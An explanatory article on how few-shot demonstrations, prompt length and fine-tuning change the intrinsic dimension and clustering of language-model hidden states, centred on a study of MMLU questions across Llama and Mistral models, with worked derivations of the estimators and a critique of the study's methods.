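# How in-context demonstrations and prompt length change the geometry of a language model's layers

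## What is measured when a prompt passes through the layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every piece of the prompt as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A vector is also a point in a space with one axis per number. Many such points form a cloud, and researchers can study how many directions the cloud fills, whether it breaks up into clusters, and how far apart the clusters are.

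The shape of the cloud of points depends on the prompt. Models tend to answer more accurately when a few worked examples precede the question, even though the examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. One possible explanation is that the examples help the model discard information irrelevant to the task, which should leave a simpler cloud. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on several kinds of cloud and with several definitions of "simpler", so their results are hard to compare without knowing which points each study collected and what it computed from them.

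### From text to vectors

The models in these studies are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then adds two updates to every vector. The attention update mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens; the feed-forward update depends on the token's own vector alone. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes the step as a running sum. For the token at position i, with the vectors h taken from the layer below, it amounts to

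a = attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = hᵢ + a + feedforward(hᵢ + a)

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is that token's representation, or hidden state. This vector has the same number of entries at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) points out. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 entries, and a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 vectors.

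In a decoder-only model, the attention term for position i runs only from h₁ to hᵢ, so a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens. The first token's representation is the same whatever question follows it, and only the last token's representation can depend on the entire prompt. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's top-layer vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, give the last token's access to the whole prompt and its role in prediction as their reasons for using its representation to represent a whole input.

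When multiple-choice questions all end in "Answer:", the last token is always a colon, and its vector before the first layer is the same for every question (ignoring position encoding). By the top layer, this vector determines whether the model outputs "A" or "B". Attention introduces the differences among these vectors, layer by layer.

### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

A demonstration, or shot, is a worked input-output pair inside the prompt. The prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" contains two demonstrations and a query, and a competent model continues it with "late". A prompt without demonstrations is zero-shot. In-context learning (ICL) means doing a task from what the prompt contains, with no change to the weights. Demonstrations only add tokens before the query, so they can affect the answer only through attention. They also make the prompt longer, so an experiment that compares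 zero shots with five also changes the prompt length unless it controls for it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, adjusts the model's weights on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The model can then do the task from a zero-shot prompt. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs only 131,072. The low rank applies to the change in the weights and does not by itself confine the representations to a few dimensions.

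Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared in-context learning (ICL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned their models with LoRA to an accuracy comparable with that of five demonstrations, so a difference in geometry between the two conditions is unlikely to come merely from one being better at the task.

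### Prompt clouds and token clouds

A prompt cloud contains one vector from each of many prompts, usually the last token's representation, taken at a chosen layer. Its shape reflects how the model distinguishes one prompt from another. A token cloud contains the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt at that layer, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 1,024 points. Its shape reflects how the model spreads out the tokens within a single text.

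A change in one cloud does not imply any particular change in the other. The two clouds share only one point, the prompt's last token, and its position does not constrain the rest. A thousand prompts could end on almost the same vector while the tokens within each prompt are widely scattered, or the reverse.

Scrambling text appears to affect the two clouds in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues gave five language models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters 20-token sequences, some from ordinary corpora and some from corpora whose tokens they had shuffled. In the middle layers, the prompt cloud had a lower dimension for shuffled sequences than for ordinary text. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used four of the same five models and shuffled the tokens within prompts of 1,024 tokens. The dimension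 of the token cloud rose, and in the one prompt they shuffled to several degrees, more shuffling gave a higher peak. The two experiments also differ in sequence length, but Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of cloud. One plausible explanation is that random text gives the model little to abstract from, so the final vectors of different prompts vary in fewer ways, while the tokens within a shuffled prompt lose the shared context that made their vectors similar.

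Adding demonstrations to every prompt adds points to each token cloud but doesn't change the number of points in the prompt cloud. Many statistics shift with the number of points alone, so Viswanathan and colleagues cut every prompt to its first 1,024 tokens. The same caution applies to other statistics computed on token clouds, such as prompt entropy, which measures how evenly the tokens of one prompt spread over different directions.

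### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a point cloud is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any spot on it, so its ID is 2. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and their ID measures how many can vary independently near a given point.

Most of this literature builds on TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), an estimator of intrinsic dimension that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so when d is large, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, and a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther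 away than its nearest. A ratio close to 1 between the two distances therefore indicates a high dimension.

The derivation is short. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from one point to its first and second neighbours. In d dimensions the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has volume v₁ = ωr₁ᵈ, where ω is a constant for each d, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume v₂ = ω(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). If points fall at random with constant density, v₁ and v₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The ratio of two such draws exceeds a number x with probability 1/(1 + x), whatever the density. Now write μ for r₂/r₁. The constant ω cancels, which leaves v₂/v₁ = μᵈ − 1, and so the chance that μ exceeds some value m is

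P(μ > m) = 1/(1 + mᵈ − 1) = m⁻ᵈ.

This is a Pareto distribution, and its only unknown is d. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is 2 for a flat sheet, 1.11 in ten dimensions and about 1.05 in twenty.

To estimate d from n points, one takes the probability density, dμ⁻ᵈ⁻¹, and looks for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The logarithm of the likelihood is n log d − (d + 1) Σ log μᵢ. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

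d̂ = n / Σ log μᵢ.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which sum to 0.423, so the estimate is 5/0.423, or about 11.8. Five points are far too few, since the ratio of 1.20 alone accounts for over two fifths of the sum, and without it the estimate would be 16.6. An unbiased version of the formula replaces n with n − 1 in the numerator and gives about 9.5, but this correction is negligible with the thousands of points in a typical study. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of ratios instead of using the formula, and they discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

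TwoNN needs the density to be roughly constant only as far as the second neighbour, which is a mild requirement, and it ranks among the top performers of its family in the tests of *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). But because it uses only the closest neighbours, it can mistake short-range noise for extra dimensions. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generated 5,000 points along a spiral, which has one true dimension, and added a little noise in all three coordinates. TwoNN estimated the dimension of these points as 2.99.

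Their remedy, Gride, applies the same idea to more distant neighbours. It takes the ratio of the distance to neighbour number 2k to the distance to neighbour number k. Under constant density this ratio has the distribution

f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k − 1) + 1)),

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the probabilities add up to one. With k = 1 the expression shrinks to dμ⁻ᵈ⁻¹ and Gride coincides with TwoNN. For larger k no closed formula for d̂ exists, so a computer searches for the most likely value. The likelihood curves of different dimensions also overlap less as k grows, as plots in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) show. In exchange, the density must now stay constant over a wider neighbourhood. The usual practice is to compute the estimate for many values of k and to pick one from a range where it barely moves.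 Doimo and colleagues settled on k = 16, and so compared the 32nd neighbour with the 16th; Viswanathan and colleagues compared the 4th with the 2nd. Absolute values from different papers are thus not strictly interchangeable, quite apart from the tendency of all such estimators to read low when the true dimension is high and points are scarce.

### Participation ratio

A second way to count dimensions ignores neighbours and looks at how the variance of the whole cloud is distributed. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which the cloud is most spread out and gives a variance λ for each. The participation ratio is

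PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio of three equal variances is 3. With variances 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud still extends along three axes, but so unevenly that its effective dimension is 2. If one variance is much larger than all the others, the ratio approaches 1.

Curvature makes the two measures differ. Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet wound into a spiral in three-dimensional space, and got 2.01, because the sheet is flat near any one point. The participation ratio depends on the variances of the whole roll. If the roll is about as wide as it is thick, the three variances are similar and the participation ratio is close to 3.

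In more dimensions, the gap between the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can be arbitrarily large. The curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 10t, sin 10t has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the single number t fixes the position. Its participation ratio is 20, because all 20 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Adding 20 more coordinates of the same form that depend on a second, independent number turns the curve into a curved sheet with an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 40. A layer that folded this sheet further without tearing it could raise the participation ratio without changing the intrinsic dimension. Two studies that applied different measures to the same points could even report opposite trends in "dimensionality" and both be right.

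Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, notes that intrinsic dimension has no unique definition. He applies the TwoNN reasoning to a flat Gaussian cloud with a separate spread along each axis and derives a dimension that depends on those spreads. In BERT-base, an older language model, and in a small distilled Qwen model, this dimension decreases as token embeddings pass through the layers, whereas neighbour-based estimates usually rise before they fall.

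### The usual profile across depth

The ID profile is a plot of intrinsic dimension against layer. Earlier researchers had found a hump-shaped profile in image classifiers, with the dimension rising in the early layers and falling in the later ones. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, reported a similar rise and fall in transformers. They mainly studied protein and image models rather than ordinary language models. The ESM-2 family processes proteins as strings of amino acids, and the iGPT family processes images as strings of pixels. They measured a kind of prompt cloud in which each point was the average of all token vectors in one sequence, rather than the last token's vector.

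In the protein models, the TwoNN dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models of 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again at the end. In the image models, the dimension peaked at similar values, and in the two larger ones it dipped to about 22 before a second, shallower peak. Valeriani and colleagues reported only preliminary results for ordinary text. In Llama-2-70B, run on a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, the dimension had three peaks and two dips.

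Cheng and colleagues found that last-token vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space had intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10. The phase of high intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Joshi and colleagues examined 28 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and also saw a rise followed by a fall. This pattern was clear in the output of the feed-forward step and more gradual in the residual stream, so where in a layer a study takes its vectors affects how sharp the profile looks.

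Mabrok reports the most recent measurements, for six language models from three families. He pooled the hidden states of every token across many Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 vectors per layer, so the result is strictly neither a prompt cloud nor a token cloud. The table gives his TwoNN peaks and his values from an older estimator that uses more neighbours, for which he also reports the last layer.

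| Model | Peak ID (TwoNN) | Vector length | Peak ID (older estimator) | Last-layer ID (older estimator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 19.2 | 768 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 20.2 | 1,600 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-125M | 19.5 | 768 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20.9 | 2,048 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 21.7 | 768 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 22.1 | 2,048 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Within each family, the height of the peak hardly changes from the small models to the large ones, although the vectors have at least twice as many dimensions. The peak's share of the available dimensions therefore falls from between 2 and 3% to little over 1%. Mabrok calls the pattern universal, but tested only six models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama-2-70B has been found to have several peaks. A single peak is better described as the common case. Models seem to learn this pattern during training.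 Valeriani and colleagues found a flat profile in the largest image model before training, and Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew over the training of Pythia, whose developers have published intermediate versions.

The meaning of the hump is less settled. In the protein models, the low-dimensional stretch after the peak held the most useful information. Roughly 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours there shared its evolutionary superfamily, against 40% in the last layer, so Valeriani and colleagues link low dimension with abstract content. Cheng and colleagues disagree for language models, because simple classifiers trained on their models' hidden states began to do reasonably well on grammar and meaning around the peak, where the dimension is highest. When Joshi and colleagues passed intermediate vectors through the unembedding matrix, confident answers tended to appear at or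 just after the peak. A lower dimension alone therefore does not show that a layer has isolated what matters for a task.

Cheng et al. and Mabrok both used plain prose with no task or demonstrations, so their profiles are a reasonable baseline. If worked examples reorganise a model's representations, they could change the height of the peak, the layer where it occurs, or how far the dimension falls afterwards.

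## Exam questions from 57 subjects with zero to five demonstrations

Doimo and colleagues looked for such changes by giving six language models the same exam questions after zero, one, two or five demonstrations. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model and ran it on the questions without demonstrations. They released a preprint in September 2024 and presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. These were among the most accurate open models on this exam in May 2024, but newer models have since replaced them.

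### Questions, prompts and models

The questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test that covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Each question has four options, A to D, and the model has to output the right letter. Some subjects have little more than 100 test questions and the largest has 1,534, so Doimo and colleagues drew at most 200 from each, which left 9,181. Each prompt cloud contains one last-token representation per question, taken just after the normalisation step at the start of every layer.

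Doimo and colleagues' conference slides show a two-shot prompt. It starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra, then gives two solved questions and an unsolved one followed by "Answer:". The demonstrations come from MMLU's development set, which has only five solved questions per subject. Doimo and colleagues sampled these, whereas most evaluations present them in a fixed order.

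For fine-tuning, they combined the development set with up to 40 questions per subject from MMLU's validation set (up to 20 for the two smaller Llama 2 models). This gave 1,439 training examples, or 1,065 for those two models. They trained LoRA corrections of rank 64, or 128 for the 70-billion-parameter models. The table shows how closely the fine-tuned models match five-shot accuracy on the full test set.

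| Model | Layers | Zero-shot accuracy | Five-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 62.1% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 75.0% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 55.9% | 62.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 37.5% | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 65.5% | 68.8% | 71.1% |

The match between demonstrations and fine-tuning is good for both Llama 3 models and weakest for Llama-2-7B, where fine-tuning scores almost five points higher. Demonstrations raise accuracy by only three points in Llama-3-8B, the model that Doimo and colleagues describe in most detail. Any large change in its geometry therefore accompanies a small change in accuracy.

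### Clusters as peaks of density

A cluster in this study is a density peak, a region where points lie closer together than in the surrounding space. Doimo and colleagues find these peaks with the Advanced Density Peaks algorithm. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance or assume that clusters are convex.

Density means points per unit of volume, and volume depends on dimension, so the procedure starts with the intrinsic dimension d, estimated with Gride at k = 16. The density around point i is then

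ρᵢ = k / (N · Vᵢ), with Vᵢ = ωrᵢᵈ,

where N is the number of points, rᵢ is the distance from point i to its 16th neighbour and ω is a constant for each d. Suppose this distance is 1 for one prompt and 1.1 for another. In 14 dimensions the first prompt sits in a region 1.1¹⁴, or 3.8, times as dense. Using the full 4,096 coordinates instead of the intrinsic dimension would turn the same 10% difference in distance into a density ratio with 170 digits.

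A point counts as a local peak if it is denser than all of its 16 nearest neighbours and is not among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. Following these links from any point leads through increasingly dense points to the peak of its cluster.

A point of cluster α lies on the border with cluster β if one of its 16 nearest neighbours belongs to β and no other point of α is closer to that neighbour. The densest border point is called the saddle. If the density at the saddle is nearly as high as at the peak, the two clusters may be a single cluster whose density looks uneven because of random sampling.

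A significance test decides such cases by comparing the log density at the peak with that at the saddle. It merges the two clusters unless the difference is large relative to its statistical error. A density estimate from 16 neighbours has a random error of roughly 1/√16, or 25%, so a peak 20% denser than its saddle could easily be noise, while one four times as dense probably isn't. A setting called Z controls how strict the test is. At Z = 0 every local peak remains a separate cluster, and higher values merge more of them. Doimo and colleagues use the software's default, 1.6.

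The saddles also show which clusters resemble each other. The dissimilarity of clusters α and β is

S = log ρ_max − log ρ_αβ,

where ρ_max is the density of the highest peak in the cloud and ρ_αβ the density at the saddle between the two clusters. Suppose the highest peak has a log density of 10, and the saddles have log densities of 8 between philosophy and law, 5 between law and physics, and 3 between philosophy and physics. Philosophy and law have the smallest dissimilarity, 2, so they merge first. The merged cluster's saddle with physics gets the average of 5 and 3, which is 4, and physics joins at a dissimilarity of 6. Repeating this until one cluster remains produces a tree.

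Doimo and colleagues also count core points, which are dense enough to be assigned to a cluster reliably. Their main text sets the threshold at the lowest saddle density, but an appendix caption refers to the highest. Under either definition, a large share of core points means deep valleys separate the clusters.

### Scoring clusters against subjects

The clustering uses no information about subjects. Doimo and colleagues measure how well the clusters match the subjects with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two groupings of the same points. The ARI is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they match only as well as expected by chance.

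Take three law questions and three physics questions, and suppose that one cluster contains two of the law questions while the other contains everything else. Six questions form 15 pairs. In 4 of these pairs the two questions share both a subject and a cluster, and in 6 pairs they share neither, so the two groupings agree on 10 pairs out of 15. But some agreement would arise by chance. Of the 15 pairs, 7 share a cluster and 6 share a subject, so random grouping would put 7 × 6/15 = 2.8 pairs together in both and 8 × 9/15 = 4.8 pairs apart in both, which makes 7.6 in total. The index measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the clusters cover:

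ARI = (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.32.

One misplaced question out of six thus lowers the ARI by more than two thirds. Splitting a subject also lowers the ARI, even if no cluster mixes subjects. With all law questions in one cluster, two physics questions in a second and the last physics question in a third, the ARI is 0.71. An ARI near 1 therefore requires that each cluster contain only one subject and that each subject stay in one cluster.

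### A peak in dimension and a drop in the number of clusters

In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension of the prompt cloud rises from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak near layer 16, the middle of the network. The peak is 14 with zero-shot prompts, 16.5 with five demonstrations, and 21 in the fine-tuned model. The dimension then drops sharply over three layers. After that, it declines gradually towards the output with demonstrations but rises again with zero-shot prompts.

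Demonstrations thus raise the dimension in the middle of the network and lower it near the end. Fine-tuning raises the middle peak by 7, nearly three times as much as five demonstrations do, though research on eight other datasets found a lower dimension after fine-tuning than with demonstrations. The zero-shot peak of 14 and the five-shot peak of 16.5 are also not strictly comparable. Where five-shot prompts form tight subject clusters, nearly all of the 32 neighbours that Gride uses belong to the same subject, while zero-shot neighbourhoods mix subjects more. The five-shot estimate there describes variation within a subject.

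The number of clusters also changes in the middle of the network. When the prompts contain demonstrations, the first half of Llama-3-8B has 60 to 70 clusters, close to the number of subjects (57). With zero-shot prompts it has fewer than 40, whether or not the model is fine-tuned. After layer 16 the number drops to between 10 and 20. Before layer 17, about 60% of the points are core points with demonstrations, compared with about 20% without them.

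Changes in intrinsic dimension probably don't explain the difference between 60 and 40 clusters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that in image networks, more peaks pass the significance test when the intrinsic dimension is low. But in the early layers of the language models, the dimension is similar for any number of demonstrations. After layer 16, the number of clusters stays low while the dimension falls, contrary to the pattern in image networks. The cluster counts are least certain where the dimension peaks, because density estimates of this kind are reliable only up to 15 to 20 dimensions, and the fine-tuned model exceeds that range.

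Llama-2-7B, the least accurate of the six models, is an exception because its intrinsic dimension has no peak in the middle layers. Its clusters and core points still change in those layers just as they do in the other models, so the reorganisation of clusters does not depend on a visible peak in dimension.

### Early layers and the subjects

The clusters that form in the early layers match the subjects closely when the prompts contain demonstrations. In Llama-3-8B, the ARI between clusters and subjects is below 0.27 with zero-shot prompts and reaches 0.82 with five demonstrations. It reaches 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral, although the clusterings shown in full in the appendix have values of 0.65 and 0.53. At the best layer of Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 clusters draw more than 80% of their points from a single subject.

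With more demonstrations, the best match also comes earlier in the network. In Llama-3-8B, the ARI for zero-shot prompts forms a broad plateau that extends to layer 13. One or two demonstrations produce a couple of peaks between layers 3 and 9, and five produce a single tall peak at layer 3 or 4. Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt lets the model identify the subject more accurately and in earlier layers.

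The result doesn't depend on how strict the significance test is. The table gives the number of clusters in Llama-3-8B, with their ARI with the subjects in brackets.

| Strictness Z | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep every local peak) | 70 (0.28) | 110 (0.72) | 69 (0.35) |
| 1.6 (default) | 34 (0.15) | 77 (0.82) | 34 (0.23) |
| 4 | 13 (0.02) | 57 (0.81) | 17 (0.05) |

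Even at Z = 0, one zero-shot cluster mixes 22 subjects. At Z = 4, a single zero-shot cluster covers 47 of the 57 subjects, while the five-shot clusters still correspond to subjects. The valleys between the five-shot clusters are deep enough to keep them separate at any reasonable choice of Z.

In the five-shot condition, the tree built from the saddles groups related subjects. Medicine lies near biology, philosophy near jurisprudence and moral disputes, and mathematics near physics and chemistry. Other models show similar groups, but not every association makes sense. One of Mistral's clusters combines virology with computer security, and another combines conceptual physics with medical genetics. Clusters from the same broad field also tend to lie close together in the zero-shot and fine-tuned conditions. The demonstrations mainly make the clusters purer by subject.

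### Shared text as an alternative explanation

The subject clusters may have a simpler cause than better recognition of the subject, because five-shot prompts on the same subject share much of their text. Each subject has only five solved questions, so a five-shot prompt uses all of them, assuming none is repeated. Any two five-shot prompts on astronomy then have the same introductory line and demonstrations, and differ only in the order of the demonstrations and in the final question. If all six questions are about equally long, about five sixths of the text is identical. Five demonstrations can be ordered in only 120 ways, so in a subject with 200 test questions, some prompts also share the same order.

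Attention would cluster prompts by this shared text whether or not the model had recognised the subject of the final question. If an early layer averaged information over the prompt, most of what reached the final colon would be the same for all astronomy prompts and different for law prompts, so the astronomy prompts would land close together. More demonstrations would tighten the clusters, and the effect could appear as early as layer 3.

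The differences between models also fit this explanation. If the clusters reflected understanding of the subject, they should match the subjects better in more accurate models. But with five demonstrations, the ARI in the appendix is 0.76 for Llama-2-7B, which answers 46% of the questions correctly, and 0.65 for Llama-3-70B, which answers 78.5%. Doimo and colleagues report a link with accuracy for zero-shot prompts, where the ARI is about 0.25 in the two Llama 3 models and below 0.18 in the others. However, the others include Llama-2-70B, which has higher zero-shot accuracy than Llama-3-8B.

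Other observations suggest that shared text is only part of the explanation. Zero-shot prompts share no demonstrations, yet their clusters still match the subjects better than chance. In the one-shot case, each of five demonstrations appears in about a fifth of a subject's prompts, so if clusters followed only shared demonstrations, the 57 subjects could split into as many as 285 clusters. The count with demonstrations stays near 60 or 70, but this is weak evidence because the significance test may merge groups as small as 20 to 40 prompts. The tree is also hard to explain by shared demonstrations alone, since philosophy and jurisprudence prompts lie near each other without having any in common.

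In a different setting, *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) plots hidden states for 14 high-school subjects from MMLU in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places near neighbours close together. The subjects form separate clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19. If the questions came without demonstrations, the plots would support the view that models separate subjects on their own. However, t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, and the plots don't provide a number to compare with an ARI of 0.82.

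A control experiment could settle the matter by putting demonstrations about one subject, such as law, before questions about another, such as astronomy, and varying the pairing from prompt to prompt. If the clusters followed the subject of the demonstrations, shared text would be the likely cause. If they followed the subject of the final question, the model would be extracting that subject. Prompt length would also stay about the same. Neither the published version nor the preprint by Doimo and colleagues includes this control.

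A larger pool of demonstrations would also help. The fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B contained about 25 solved questions per subject. If each prompt drew five of these at random, two prompts on the same subject would share one demonstration on average instead of five.

Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from outside MMLU, covering ten science and technology subjects and a reading test for middle-school pupils. In Llama-3-8B, the dimension again peaked around layers 15 and 16, and the ARI with the subjects exceeded 0.8 when the prompts contained demonstrations. The result therefore extends beyond MMLU. But they don't report how many different demonstrations they used, so the results on this second dataset don't rule out the shared-text explanation.

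Shared text also complicates the comparison with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models received zero-shot prompts, which have no demonstrations in common, so the prompt rather than the training may explain why their early clusters mix subjects. Running these models with five demonstrations would show whether the subject clusters appear there too. Without that test, we can infer little from the early layers about how in-context learning differs from fine-tuning.

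### Late layers and the answer letters

For the second half of the network, Doimo and colleagues compare the clusters with the answers A, B, C and D instead of the subjects. Fine-tuned models form four or five large clusters there. In Llama-3-8B, these clusters contain more than 70% of the questions between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster share the same answer letter. The ARI between the clusters and the answers in the fine-tuned models is about 0.25 for Llama-3-8B, 0.45 for Llama-3-70B and 0.2 for Mistral.

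These values look low only because the models make mistakes. Suppose the clusters sorted the questions perfectly by the letter that the model predicts, and suppose the model is right with probability p. If the four letters are equally common and the errors spread evenly over the three wrong letters, the index against the correct letters would be

ARI = [p²/4 + (1 − p)²/12 − 1/16] / [1/4 − 1/16] = ((4p − 1)/3)².

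The term p²/4 + (1 − p)²/12 is the share of pairs that have both the same predicted letter and the same correct letter, and 1/16 is the share expected by chance. For the accuracies of the fine-tuned models, the formula gives 0.28 for Llama-3-8B, 0.52 for Llama-3-70B and 0.22 for Mistral. All three measured values come close to these limits, so the fine-tuned models appear to sort the questions almost completely by the answer they are about to give. (One caption in the appendix refers to predicted letters instead of correct ones, but values this close to the limits fit the correct letters better.)

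The ARI stays below 0.05 in the smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral, when the prompt includes demonstrations, even though their five-shot accuracy matches or slightly exceeds their accuracy after fine-tuning. With demonstrations, one cluster contains 70% of the questions in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. With zero-shot prompts, four clusters together contain about the same share, but each mixes the answer letters roughly equally.

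The five-shot representations may still contain the answer. The output layer can choose the right letter as long as the points lie on the correct side of a boundary, even if they crowd close to it. When they do, the density doesn't dip between the letters, and the algorithm finds no separate peaks. Doimo and colleagues suggest that peaks appear when a model becomes more confident and its points move away from the boundaries. The training results fit this account. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B answers 94.8% of its training questions correctly but only 64.8% of the test questions, and a model that has nearly memorised its training set tends to be confident even when it is wrong. Clusters by letter may therefore reflect how confident a model is more than how much it knows.

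Doimo and colleagues' explanation for the falling dimension in the late layers is less convincing for the smaller models. They argue that a model about to output a letter needs fewer features, and that the dimension is lower in conditions where the clusters match the letters better. In Llama-3-8B, however, the dimension falls towards the output with five demonstrations and rises with none, although the clusters don't match the letters in either case. So the dimension can evidently fall without the representations clustering by answer.

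Llama-3-70B, the largest Llama 3 model, behaves more like a fine-tuned one. Between layers 40 and 77, about 80% of the few-shot prompts fall into five large clusters, and in four of these a single answer letter accounts for more than 90% of the points. The ARI with the answers stays between 0.35 and 0.40 for one, two or five demonstrations, but decays from 0.3 to 0.05 for none. Llama-2-70B, equally large but less accurate, shows the same tendency more weakly. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the geometries of in-context learning and fine-tuning converge as models become more accurate. This conclusion is tentative because the study includes only two models of this size, but it implies that results from the 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to stronger ones.

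### Where fine-tuning changes the layers

To locate the effect of fine-tuning more directly, Doimo and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap between each layer before and after it. For each question, they computed the share of its k nearest neighbours that are the same in both versions of the layer. If a question's five nearest neighbours are A, B, C, D and E before fine-tuning and A, B, C, F and G afterwards, its overlap is 3/5. The average over all questions is 1 if fine-tuning changes no question's neighbours. Rotating all the points together or stretching them evenly does not change the overlap.

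The overlap drops most sharply in the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral it falls from 0.5 to roughly 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, and in Llama-3-70B from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. The clusters by answer letter emerge at about the same layers. Both versions received zero-shot prompts, so this comparison isolates the effect of training, unlike the one with five-shot prompts.

But fine-tuning also changes the first half of the network. An overlap of 0.5 at layer 13 means that training has already replaced half of each question's neighbours. Changes accumulate with depth because every layer works on the output of the layers below it, so equal changes to the weights of all layers could still produce a declining overlap. Doimo and colleagues suggest concentrating LoRA's corrections in the later layers, but they didn't test whether this preserves accuracy.

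### Class separation in newer models

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, examined newer models with far more demonstrations. Their design avoids the problem of shared text, though it does not repeat the MMLU experiment. They gave sentences with one of two labels to eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They derived the labels from the model itself by choosing a layer and a direction w in its space. A sentence with representation h gets the label 1 if ⟨w, h⟩ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each prompt contains labelled sentences of both kinds, so the text of the demonstrations alone does not reveal the final sentence's label.

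They then tracked the last layer as the number of demonstrations grew into the hundreds, with 200 runs for each combination of layer and direction. When the labels followed a direction along which the sentences vary strongly, accuracy rose and the clouds of the two classes became smaller, lower in dimension and easier for a linear classifier to separate. When the labels followed a direction along which the sentences vary weakly, such as the 128th principal component, accuracy improved far less and the clouds hardly changed. Across all conditions, the dimension of the class clouds correlated with accuracy at −0.87. The lower dimension may not cause the better answers, since both depend on the number of demonstrations and the choice of direction.

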